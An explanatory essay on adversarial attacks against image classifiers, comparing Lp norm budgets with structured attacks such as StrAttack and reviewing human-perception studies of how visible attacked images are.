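# Structured adversarial attacks beyond Lp norms, and whether their failures are easier to interpret

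## What is a norm budget, and what could replace it?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model err. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn the model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". In most of this research, the attacker has a norm budget, which limits how far the pixel values may move. Structured attacks instead limit the kind of change, for example to altering only certain regions of a picture, rotating, warping or recolouring it, or producing the altered picture with an image generator. Their advocates argue that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, and that the errors these attacks cause are easier to interpret, so that a person learns more about why the model failed.

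### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with ten labels; the larger ImageNet has 1,000. A neural network computes one score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is higher when the scores fit the correct label less well.

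Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to force a wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one, such as "truck" for a photograph of a frog. They also want every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. Usually the attacker is assumed to have white-box access, meaning all the model's parameters and the ability to compute how each pixel affects each score. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

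### The size of a change

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If x is the original list and x + δ the altered one, then δ is the list of differences, and an Lp norm condenses that list into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the versions in common use:

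- L0 counts the values that changed.
- L2 is Euclidean length: square every difference, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color channels each, which makes 3,072 values. One way to alter it is to change every value by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Another is to turn one black pixel white, which changes its three channels from 0 to 1.

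| | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 3 |
| L2 | √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 | 1 |

The two changes have nearly the same L2 norm, but the images look very different. The first change slightly brightens the image, or adds a faint grain if some values go up and others down. The second adds a white dot. (Carlini and Wagner count pixels rather than single values for L0, which would make the first row 1,024 and 1.) None of the three norms depends on where the changes fall, so a compact patch over the frog's eye has the same norms as the same differences scattered across the pond.

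The norm budget, usually written ε, is the largest norm that δ may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of models hardened against attack, uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. In the table, the white dot exceeds both CIFAR-10 budgets. The uniform shift exactly meets the L-infinity budget, but its L2 norm is about three and a half times the L2 budget.

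### How an attack finds its change

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks inside a fixed budget for the change that raises the loss most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget and then repeat three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 3,072 values this gives the direction, up or down, in which the loss grows.
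2. Move every value a small fixed amount in that direction.
3. Project the result back onto the budget: any value that has strayed further than ε from its original goes back to the limit.

That is the L-infinity version. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole of δ until its length fits.

Such small movements can overturn a confident prediction because their effects add up. According to the first-order estimate in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), the best L-infinity attack close to the original image raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients. Each of the 3,072 input values contributes almost nothing, but the attacker chooses the direction of every change to raise the loss.

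The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) turns the problem round. The attacker fixes the error and looks for the smallest change that produces it, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

in which the first term is the norm of the change and f is a misclassification loss. The f that Carlini and Wagner settled on compares logits:

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ)

The misclassification loss falls as the target class's score approaches that of its strongest rival, and becomes negative when the target takes the lead. The attacker uses κ to set how large that lead must be. With κ at zero, any lead is enough, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that a slight further change to the image may then undo the error. The constant c weights the misclassification loss against the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner run a binary search for the smallest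 c that works, because the search never leaves the original image if c is too small and makes a needlessly large change if c is too large. The L0 norm is a count, which does not rise smoothly and so has no usable gradient. For that norm, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least.

A successful attack proves that the model has a weak spot, but an attack may fail only because it searched badly. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, yet Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image.

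### Training against attacks

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD to find changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the parameters should minimise the largest loss that any permitted change can cause. Models trained this way are called robust models, and all others are called standard models.

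Their 2017 CIFAR-10 results, since surpassed, show that the method makes a model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. They trained with a budget of 8/255, using seven PGD steps of 2/255 each. The robust model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack. A network they trained only on unaltered images classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. By 2021, the top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard reached 92.2% on unaltered images and 66.6% under a set of stronger attacks with the same budget.

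*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes this kind of gradient-based training as an empirically successful way to make networks robust. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, finds that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did, but a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

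### Why norms became the standard

The first norms were chosen fairly casually. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that the paper that introduced adversarial examples for neural networks used L2 without deriving a threshold. The argument for L-infinity, made a little later, was based on the precision of image files, since a change smaller than one brightness step, 1/255, surely cannot alter what a picture shows. That argument is sound for changes that small, but the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows eight steps and so needs another justification.

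The norm ball (the set of all images within ε of the original) let researchers label attacked images without looking at them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes it as a label propagation mechanism, in which a person labels one photograph and everyone agrees to extend that label to every image close enough to it. The agreement holds only while ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could get right.

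Norm budgets are also unusually easy to work with mathematically. Projecting onto an L-infinity budget means clipping each value separately, which takes so little compute that it can be done thousands of times during training. Norm budgets also make it possible to prove robustness. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a model locally robust at an image if every image within ε of it gets the same label, and a certificate is a proof of this. One simple kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the logits can change. Suppose the correct class's logit leads each rival's by at least 3, and no lead can shrink by more than 2 per unit of L2 distance. Then no change with an L2 norm below 1.5 can flip the label, including changes found by attacks not yet invented.

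Finally, a fixed budget lets people compare results. RobustBench, whose 2021 edition included more than 120 evaluations, ranked models by the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack at the same ε. But the ranking can change with ε. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved ε away from the RobustBench values in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by five or more places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two under L-infinity. They recommend reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε.

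Defenders of the norm budget generally don't claim that it models human vision. Zhao calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but value it because it is precise. They add that a model that fails inside so small a ball will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. Mangal and colleagues report criticisms that the budget is both too weak, since real attackers need not keep to it, and too strong, since it gives the attacker control of every pixel. They still regard robustness within it as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. Nobody has fully met that requirement, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness to norm-bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

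### Other ways to draw the line

Croce and colleagues define an attack more generally than their leaderboard requires. There is a set of permitted changes, chosen so that the true label survives all of them, and the attacker searches that set. A norm ball is one such set. Structured attacks use others:

- An attack can keep to chosen regions, changing a few blocks of pixels and leaving the rest untouched.
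- It can apply a geometric or colour transformation, such as a small rotation, a smooth warp or a shift of hue.
- It can limit a learned distance, such as LPIPS, which compares the internal activations of a neural network on the two images and which its makers fitted to human judgements of similarity.
- It can work through an image generator, altering the generator's internal variables so that the result still looks like a photograph of something.

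These categories overlap, and many structured attacks also keep a norm limit. Unrestricted attacks have no distance limit. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) argues for a definition of this kind, under which an altered image counts as adversarial if its true label is unchanged but the model now gets it wrong. A slight rotation that fools the model then qualifies, even though it changes many pixel values and so has a large Lp distance.

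This seems clearly better as a definition, because it is closer to what people originally meant by an adversarial example. But somebody now has to check the true label, and the norm ball was attractive largely because it avoided that check. Its other conveniences are also lost to varying degrees. An angle of rotation is easy to cap, but no formula as simple as clipping brings an image back within a given LPIPS distance.

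### Three senses of "interpretable"

The second claim for structured attacks is that their failures are easier to interpret, but "interpret" is a loose term. A typical definition of interpretability, from *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), is the extent to which a human can understand how the model decides. A failure can fit this definition in at least three ways, referred to below as "located", "recognisable" and "predictive", and an attack may achieve one without the others.

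A saliency map shows which pixels or regions most affect a model's output, according to some chosen calculation. A failure is located if the change falls in the areas the map highlights. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an L0 method that Carlini and Wagner describe, is the extreme case. It computes a saliency map from the gradients of the logits, changes the highest-ranked pixels, and repeats. Because the attack uses the map to choose which pixels to change, the match between the changes and the map is not independent evidence about the cause of the error.

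A failure is recognisable if a person can say what changed. Borji shows a picture of a banana with a sticker beside it, which a network labels a toaster. Anyone can see the sticker, but the picture alone doesn't show whether its colour, shape or shine caused the error.

The predictive sense is the most demanding, because the explanation has to forecast errors that nobody has yet observed. Mangal and colleagues illustrate it with a schematic example, not an experiment. A model correctly labels a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, but does so because it associates the ball with the class "dog". If that explanation is right, the model should also label a cat beside a tennis ball as a dog, and in their illustration it does. Anyone with access to the model could test such a forecast on a new photograph, and it could turn out wrong.

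## Does a small norm mean a change people cannot see?

The criticism that Lp distance is a poor measure of what people see combines two claims, and the evidence for one is much stronger than for the other. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It is not necessary because images can look alike even when the distance between them is large, and it is not sufficient because images can look different even when the distance is small.

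A change does not need a small norm to be hard to notice, because a slight rotation gives almost every pixel a new value. Sharif and colleagues measured two pairs of similar-looking pictures at CIFAR-10 size, in which a small rotation and shift had made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both pairs, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual budget of 0.5, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that a shift of a single pixel is subtle to a person but large in any Lp norm for most images.

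Raising ε to 0.87 would fit the rotated dog inside the ball, but it would also let an attacker grey out any picture, which takes only 0.5. At any given distance from an original, some images are obviously different from it and others would take a person a long time to tell apart from it.

Sufficiency matters more for how researchers use the norm ball, because they give every image inside it the original's label. If some of those images no longer show what the original shows, that label is wrong for them, and adversarial training teaches the model to classify them differently from people.

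### Three studies with 399 participants

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States online. Each person labelled 25 small pictures, choosing from ten labels, and rated their confidence from one to five. One group saw unaltered pictures, a second saw ordinary attacks meant only to fool a network, and a third saw pictures altered by a similar amount but meant to mislead people as well. The attacks targeted the robust models of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, so a drop in accuracy between groups suggests that the alteration changed what people took the picture to show.

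The researchers ran one study per norm. For L0 they used MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The last three columns give people's average accuracy.

| Norm and pictures | Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Built to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
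| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% is the most striking number, and it comes from the least automatic procedure. A member of the team redrew 75 digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output, trying to change as few pixels as possible. The edits changed an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784, which is enough for a short pen stroke. People were confident in their wrong answers, at 4.19 out of five. The ordinary attack, the saliency-map method of the previous section, changed slightly more pixels (4.90%) but did not measurably reduce people's accuracy. This convincingly shows that the number of changed pixels doesn't determine what people see, but it doesn't show that attack software produces such digits without human editing.

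In the other two studies, software made both kinds of altered picture under the same limit on the norm. The researchers steered one set of attacks towards high structural similarity (SSIM), an index that compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images, and the other towards low SSIM. Any gap in accuracy between the two sets is therefore due to the kind of change and not its norm.

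But the budgets are very large. An L2 norm of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes every value by about 28 brightness steps, compared with about two for a norm of 0.5. The L-infinity budget of 0.1 is 25.5 steps, compared with the usual eight. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from earlier work, but they found no published limit for an imperceptible L2 change, so they chose 6 by trial. At 0.1, even the ordinary attack, which was not designed to mislead people, lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points, so that budget was too large.

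These studies therefore show that keeping a change within the budgets they used does not guarantee that people can't see it, but they leave the question open for the customary budgets. Sharif and colleagues caution that their result does not mean published adversarial examples are perceptible, because a particular attack can still produce invisible changes under a budget that also permits visible ones. They also grant that at lower thresholds it may be impossible to fool people, though the attacks on the network might then fail too.

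They considered SSIM as a replacement and found that it can score similar images low and images of different people high. The slightly turned horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 against its original. A portrait of one actor with another's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the same portrait with some noise added (0.87).

### When does a change become noticeable?

Participants may notice something wrong with a picture and still label it "cat". In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the point at which people first notice a change, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. They had surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

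The hypothesis they tested is that there is some p for which people notice a change exactly when its p-norm passes a threshold. The threshold may differ from picture to picture, but p may not. (For any p above zero, the p-norm raises each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. L2 is the case p = 2.)

Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, stopping when the picture first looked different from the original. They could step back to check. Each photograph had ten directions of change. Two came from attacks on a network, PGD and its one-step forerunner, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The researchers designed the other eight by hand, as boxes, scattered dots or patches over the animal's eyes. They also added four trials in which the picture suddenly became very noisy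 at step 20, to catch people who were pressing the key without looking. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all four.

The hand-designed directions make it possible to test every p at once. In each of them, all the chosen values move by the same number of brightness steps, a, towards the far end of the scale. If s values change, then

p-norm of the change = a × s^(1/p)

One direction altered the red values of 288 random pixels in the cat photograph, and another altered 288 red values around the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one at 62. People who judged by any p-norm would have noticed both at the same step, because s is 288 for both and their norms are therefore equal when a is equal. When the median participant noticed each change, the scattered one had about 1.7 times the norm of the other, whether measured by L1, L2, L-infinity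 or any other p-norm. L0 is 288 for both changes at every strength, so it can't explain why people miss either change at first and see it later.

The norms leave out more than attention to eyes. On the panda, people noticed a change to all three colour channels of 96 random pixels at 31 steps, but a change to only the red channel of 288 random pixels, which alters the same number of values, at 57.5 steps. They noticed a change to a central square of the panda at 6 steps and the same change to the whole picture at 9.5 steps, although the whole-picture change is at least as large under every p-norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

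The 3-norm still did better than the other pixel norms, SSIM, the earth mover's distance (the cost of turning one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's) and distance inside a neural network. Sen and colleagues scored each measure by how much it varied across all the just-noticeable versions of a picture, since a perfect measure would give them all the same value, and the 3-norm varied least.

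Two of the changes to the cat show why an intermediate p fits. The median participant noticed a change to a small rectangle of 288 values at 35 steps, and a change to a large square of 30,603 values at 12. People need less change per value when more values change, but changing a hundred times as many values cut the threshold only to about a third. L-infinity ignores the number of values, so under it the just-noticeable change to the rectangle is nearly three times as large as the one to the square. L2 gives the number too much weight, and the square's change is 3.5 times as large as the rectangle's. Under the 3-norm, the square's change is still larger, but only by a factor of 1.6. Like every Lp norm, the 3-norm ignores where the changes are, such as whether they cover the cat's eyes.

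Distance measured inside a neural network did worst. This is unsurprising, because attacks are designed to find changes that affect a network more than they affect people. But a better-designed distance of this kind can do well. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between one version of LPIPS and people's judgements of attacked images.

Sen and colleagues reject the hypothesis that one threshold separates visible from invisible changes in every direction, but a norm budget doesn't require that much. A researcher who only wants invisible changes can set ε for the most visible direction and accept that it is stricter than necessary in the others. For ImageNet pictures, the usual 4/255 may be close to that limit. When the median participant noticed the FGSM change to the panda, the change had an L1 norm of about 1.07 million, an average of four brightness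 steps across 268,203 values. This result comes from one photograph, and the participants could compare it with the original, which a person checking images in practice often can't do.

### Ratings of ordinary attack noise

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested attacked images the way engineers test image compression. They cropped twelve ImageNet photographs and ran six attacks on each at five strengths, producing 360 attacked images. Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting saw each one beside its original and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The researchers then compared the average ratings with the three usual norms and fifteen measures of image fidelity.

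They conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible an attack is. Their results support this for L-infinity, whose rank correlation with the ratings was only 0.645 (1 would mean that it ranked the images as people did). L0 reached 0.915. But L2 reached 0.958, which is higher than SSIM (0.939) and close to the best measure, a model of human vision called MAD (0.973).

L2 does less well on the other main score, the linear correlation after fitting a curve, where it gets 0.914 and SSIM gets 0.936. But the second-best measure on that score, at 0.962, is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, one of the recommended substitutes for Lp norms. It is calculated from the average squared pixel difference, so for pictures of one size, as these were, it is the L2 norm on a reversed logarithmic scale.

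L2's good result here doesn't contradict Sen and colleagues, because the two experiments varied different things. Fezza and colleagues used gradient-based attacks at strengths ranging from invisible to severe, so the images differed mostly in the amount of broadly similar noise, which L2 measures well. Sen and colleagues held visibility fixed and varied the pattern, and the norms failed in that test. L2 seems a reasonable guide to how bad a given kind of noise looks, but a poor one for comparing noise with a coloured square or a rotation.

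### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

If a perturbation budget is large enough to change what a picture shows, a model should not be robust to every change within it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a sensitivity attack, the familiar kind, the model's prediction changes although the picture still shows the same thing. In an invariance attack, the prediction stays the same although the picture now shows something else. The paper's first example is a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, but that an overly robust model still classifies as a 3.

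They argue that no single ε prevents both errors, changing the answer when the digit is still the same and keeping it when the digit has changed. Take a picture of a 3, and let ε* be the distance to the nearest picture that people would call another digit. Because the norm doesn't match human judgement, some pictures further away than ε* are still plainly 3s, such as the same 3 slightly tilted. A model that is robust only up to ε* may get those wrong, while one that is robust beyond ε* must answer "3" for the nearest picture that people would call another digit.

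A better distance would ease this conflict, but a perfect one probably can't be built. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every picture of the same class is closer to the original than any picture of a different class. Anyone with such a distance could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label, so building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. This applies to learned distances as well as pixel norms.

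For their experiment they took MNIST digits and built invariance attacks without consulting any model:

1. Search the training set, allowing small rotations and shifts, for the closest picture of a different digit.
2. Work out which pixels would have to change to turn the original into that picture.
3. For L0, group those pixels into clusters and apply only as many clusters as the new digit needs. For L-infinity, move the values towards the new digit as far as ε allows.

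Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 pictures, with an average of about 26 changed pixels. The L-infinity attack succeeded on 21% at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. When one of the researchers drew the changes by hand at ε = 0.4, the rate rose to 88%.

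On the successful L0 examples, an undefended network's label matched people's new label 80% of the time, compared with between 27% and 58% for the defended models. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the undefended network's label matched people's on 33% of the examples, while the label from a network adversarially trained with that budget matched on none.

One defence was proven to have at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any L-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but it agreed with the people who had looked at the images only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-drawn examples it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label won't change, and in many of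 these examples the label should have changed.

A model can do well on the MNIST test set while ignoring what makes a 3 a 3. The digits are centred, straightened and very uniform, so crude properties can predict the label. Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of pixels above half brightness, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and isn't disturbed by noise of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

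A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is far larger than any used for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with models robust to changes that large. But they found that even models trained with an L-infinity budget below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended model. For photographs, they give illustrations instead of an experiment. In one, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm leaves the goldfinch recognisable. That change is also far larger than the budgets used for photographs, and it remained unclear whether the problem arises at those budgets.

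### Human labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 with human labellers in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR-10 model, the most robust at the time, that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The model misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 and then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

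A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the model, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The rest were too ambiguous to show any class clearly. Poor picture quality can't explain most of this, since the labellers' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

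So a small norm is not sufficient even at 8/255, where it fails for about 7% of the test set. This seems to be the most damaging result for the norm ball, because the leaderboard uses this budget and its own attack produced the invalid pictures without anyone trying to fool people. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those pictures, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also estimated from the trend across many training runs that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, regardless of the amount of training data and computing power. They estimated human accuracy at 90.46%, generously assuming that people would get every picture right that the model did.

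The human evidence is limited, though. All three labellers belonged to the research team, and the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their study as small-scale, and they put some of the pictures online as a quiz so that others could add to the study.

The result may also depend on which model the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and others, who found that small L2 changes to full-size ImageNet photographs can mislead people too, and more easily when the attacked network is robust. In another study they cite, attacks on standard networks misled people only when they had very little time to look. A norm budget of 8/255 may therefore be safe for testing a weak model but become unsafe as models improve, because attacks that still succeed against a strong model are more likely to alter what people see.

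### The norm ball as a minimum test

Defenders of norm budgets can reply that the ball is only a minimum test. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, co-written by Ian Goodfellow, says that he and his colleagues introduced the L-infinity version as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) accepts that no norm can reproduce human perception, since whether people can detect a change depends on the picture, but still calls Lp robustness a "reasonable lower bound" for robustness in human terms. Carlini and colleagues add a methodological reason for a precise limit, because without a stated threat model a defence's claims are either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

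This reply answers the first of the two claims, because a minimum test can leave out some changes that people would overlook, such as rotations, as long as nobody takes a pass as proof of general robustness. The second claim is a bigger problem, because a minimum test does need correct labels. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, about 7% of the labels in the standard CIFAR-10 test had become wrong for their model. Researchers can fix this by removing the invalid pictures, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, or by lowering ε, and the wrong labels hardly affect the conclusion for models that fail on half of the test set.

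*Motivating the Rules of the Game* gives reason to doubt that work on the toy problem will lead to broader robustness. It observes that the best defences simply optimise the norm-ball score, and that their success doesn't seem to extend to other kinds of attack. The paper tests this on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had by then withstood many attempts to break it at its L-infinity budget of 0.3. The attacker could change only the background and had to leave every pixel within two steps of the pen strokes alone, so the digit stayed readable. The model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the model, in a median of six tries and without access to its parameters.

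They also question whether attacks should have to be invisible. They looked for real systems whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers don't mind a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Borji makes a similar point about systems that process millions of images, where usually no person looks at the input. In the boxing example, the attacker has to preserve the content of the picture but can change its appearance freely, and a limit on pixel distance describes that freedom poorly at any value of ε.

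## How does an attack confine its changes to a few regions?

The usual norms do not depend on where the changes fall, and the attack with the smallest L2 norm usually changes almost every pixel a little. To confine the changes to a few regions, an attacker has to add a term to the objective that depends on position. In *Structured Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe their method, StrAttack, as the first to do this with groups of pixels. They wanted a compromise between the C&W attack described in the first section, which changes nearly every pixel slightly, and attacks that change a handful of pixels so much that anyone can see the changes.

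### A penalty on groups of pixels

StrAttack first divides the picture into groups of pixel values. A square mask of r × r pixels, covering all three colour channels, slides across the picture S pixels at a time, and the values under it at each stop form one group. If S equals r, the groups tile the picture without overlapping, and if S is smaller, they overlap. For 299 × 299 ImageNet pictures, Xu and colleagues use a 13 × 13 mask that moves 13 pixels at a time, which gives 529 groups of 507 values each. For CIFAR-10, they use a 2 × 2 mask, which gives 256 groups of 12 values.

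The penalty is the sum of the L2 norms of the groups:

g(δ) = ‖δ in group 1‖₂ + ‖δ in group 2‖₂ + …

The same penalty is used in the group lasso, a regression method. The penalty favours changes in few groups because it adds up the groups' L2 norms without squaring them. Suppose a change has an L2 norm of 1 and falls entirely in one group. The penalty is then 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over four groups, each group has a norm of 0.5, so the penalty rises to 2 even though the L2 norm of the whole change is still 1. With squared norms, the penalty would be 1 in both cases, and the attacker would gain nothing by concentrating the change. Spreading the change over more values within a group doesn't raise the penalty, since (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a norm of 1.

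The full attack minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ g(δ)

where f is the misclassification loss from the C&W attack, the second term is the squared L2 norm of the change, and γ and τ are weights. There are also two hard limits: the altered picture must stay within the valid range of 0 to 1, and no value may move by more than ε. Without the group penalty and the ε limit, this is the C&W attack.

### Solving the problem in pieces

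Ordinary gradient descent copes badly with this objective, because the norm of a group has no gradient at zero, and zero is where most groups should end up. Xu and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each part of the objective its own copy of the change and makes the copies agree in the end. Each round has five steps:

1. The distortion copy shrinks every value by the same factor (to a third, at the suggested settings).
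2. The limits copy clips every value to the permitted range.
3. The group copy shrinks each group as a block, and sets weak groups to exactly zero.
4. The loss copy takes a gradient step that lowers f, and at the same time moves towards the other three.
5. The algorithm records how far the copies still disagree, and carries this into the next round as a correction.

The first four steps each have an explicit formula, so none of them needs a search of its own.

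The third step creates the sparsity. With a threshold t, which equals τ divided by an ADMM setting called ρ, the rule is

new group = max(0, 1 − t / ‖group‖₂) × group

A group with the values (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) has a norm of 0.9 × √3 ≈ 1.56. With a threshold of 1, the factor is 1 − 1/1.56 ≈ 0.36, which shrinks each value to about 0.32. An L1 penalty, which treats each value separately, would set all three to zero because each is below the threshold. A group with the values (0.3, 0.4) has a norm of 0.5, which is also below the threshold, so both values become zero. Moderate changes can therefore remain if their neighbours in the group change too, whereas a single 0.9 alone in its group would be set to zero.

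The suggested settings make the threshold 2. A group can pass it even though the finished change to an ImageNet picture has a total L2 norm of only about 1, because the rule applies to the group plus the accumulated correction from step 5. If the loss gradient keeps favoring a change in some group while the group copy keeps it at zero, the difference accumulates until the sum passes 2. The attack therefore changes a group only if the gradient favors the change persistently.

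Shrinkage also leaves the surviving groups weaker than the attack needs, so StrAttack ends with a refinement step. It holds the change at zero for every value that did not change or changed very little (the lowest 3% of non-zero changes), drops the group penalty, and minimises the loss and the distortion again over the remaining values. Xu and colleagues report that the refinement succeeded for 73% of the changes they tried it on.

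Overlapping groups use much more memory because each group needs its own copy of the change. They also give a less sparse result, because each value in an overlap belongs to at least two groups. On CIFAR-10, the overlapping version changed an average of 562 values, compared with 487 for the tiled version, though the overlapping version's changes had a slightly lower L2 norm (0.328 against 0.353).

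### What the concentration costs

Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with the L2 version of C&W on undefended networks. They attacked 100 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with nine target labels for each. The table gives their average case, in which the target is a random wrong label. Both attacks always succeeded.

| | Values changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, C&W | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
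| ImageNet, StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, StrAttack | 487 | 7.13 | 0.353 | 0.050 |

The paper claims that StrAttack achieves this sparsity at the same level of L1, L2 and L-infinity distortion as the best existing attacks. On ImageNet, this is true only of L1. StrAttack's L2 norm is 56% higher than C&W's, and its largest single change is two and a half times as big (about 19 brightness steps against fewer than eight). On CIFAR-10, the L2 norms are nearly equal, but StrAttack's largest change is over a third bigger, although the paper's text says StrAttack does better there. The claim fits MNIST best, where StrAttack's L-infinity norm is lower (0.47 against 0.53), though its L2 norm is 14% higher.

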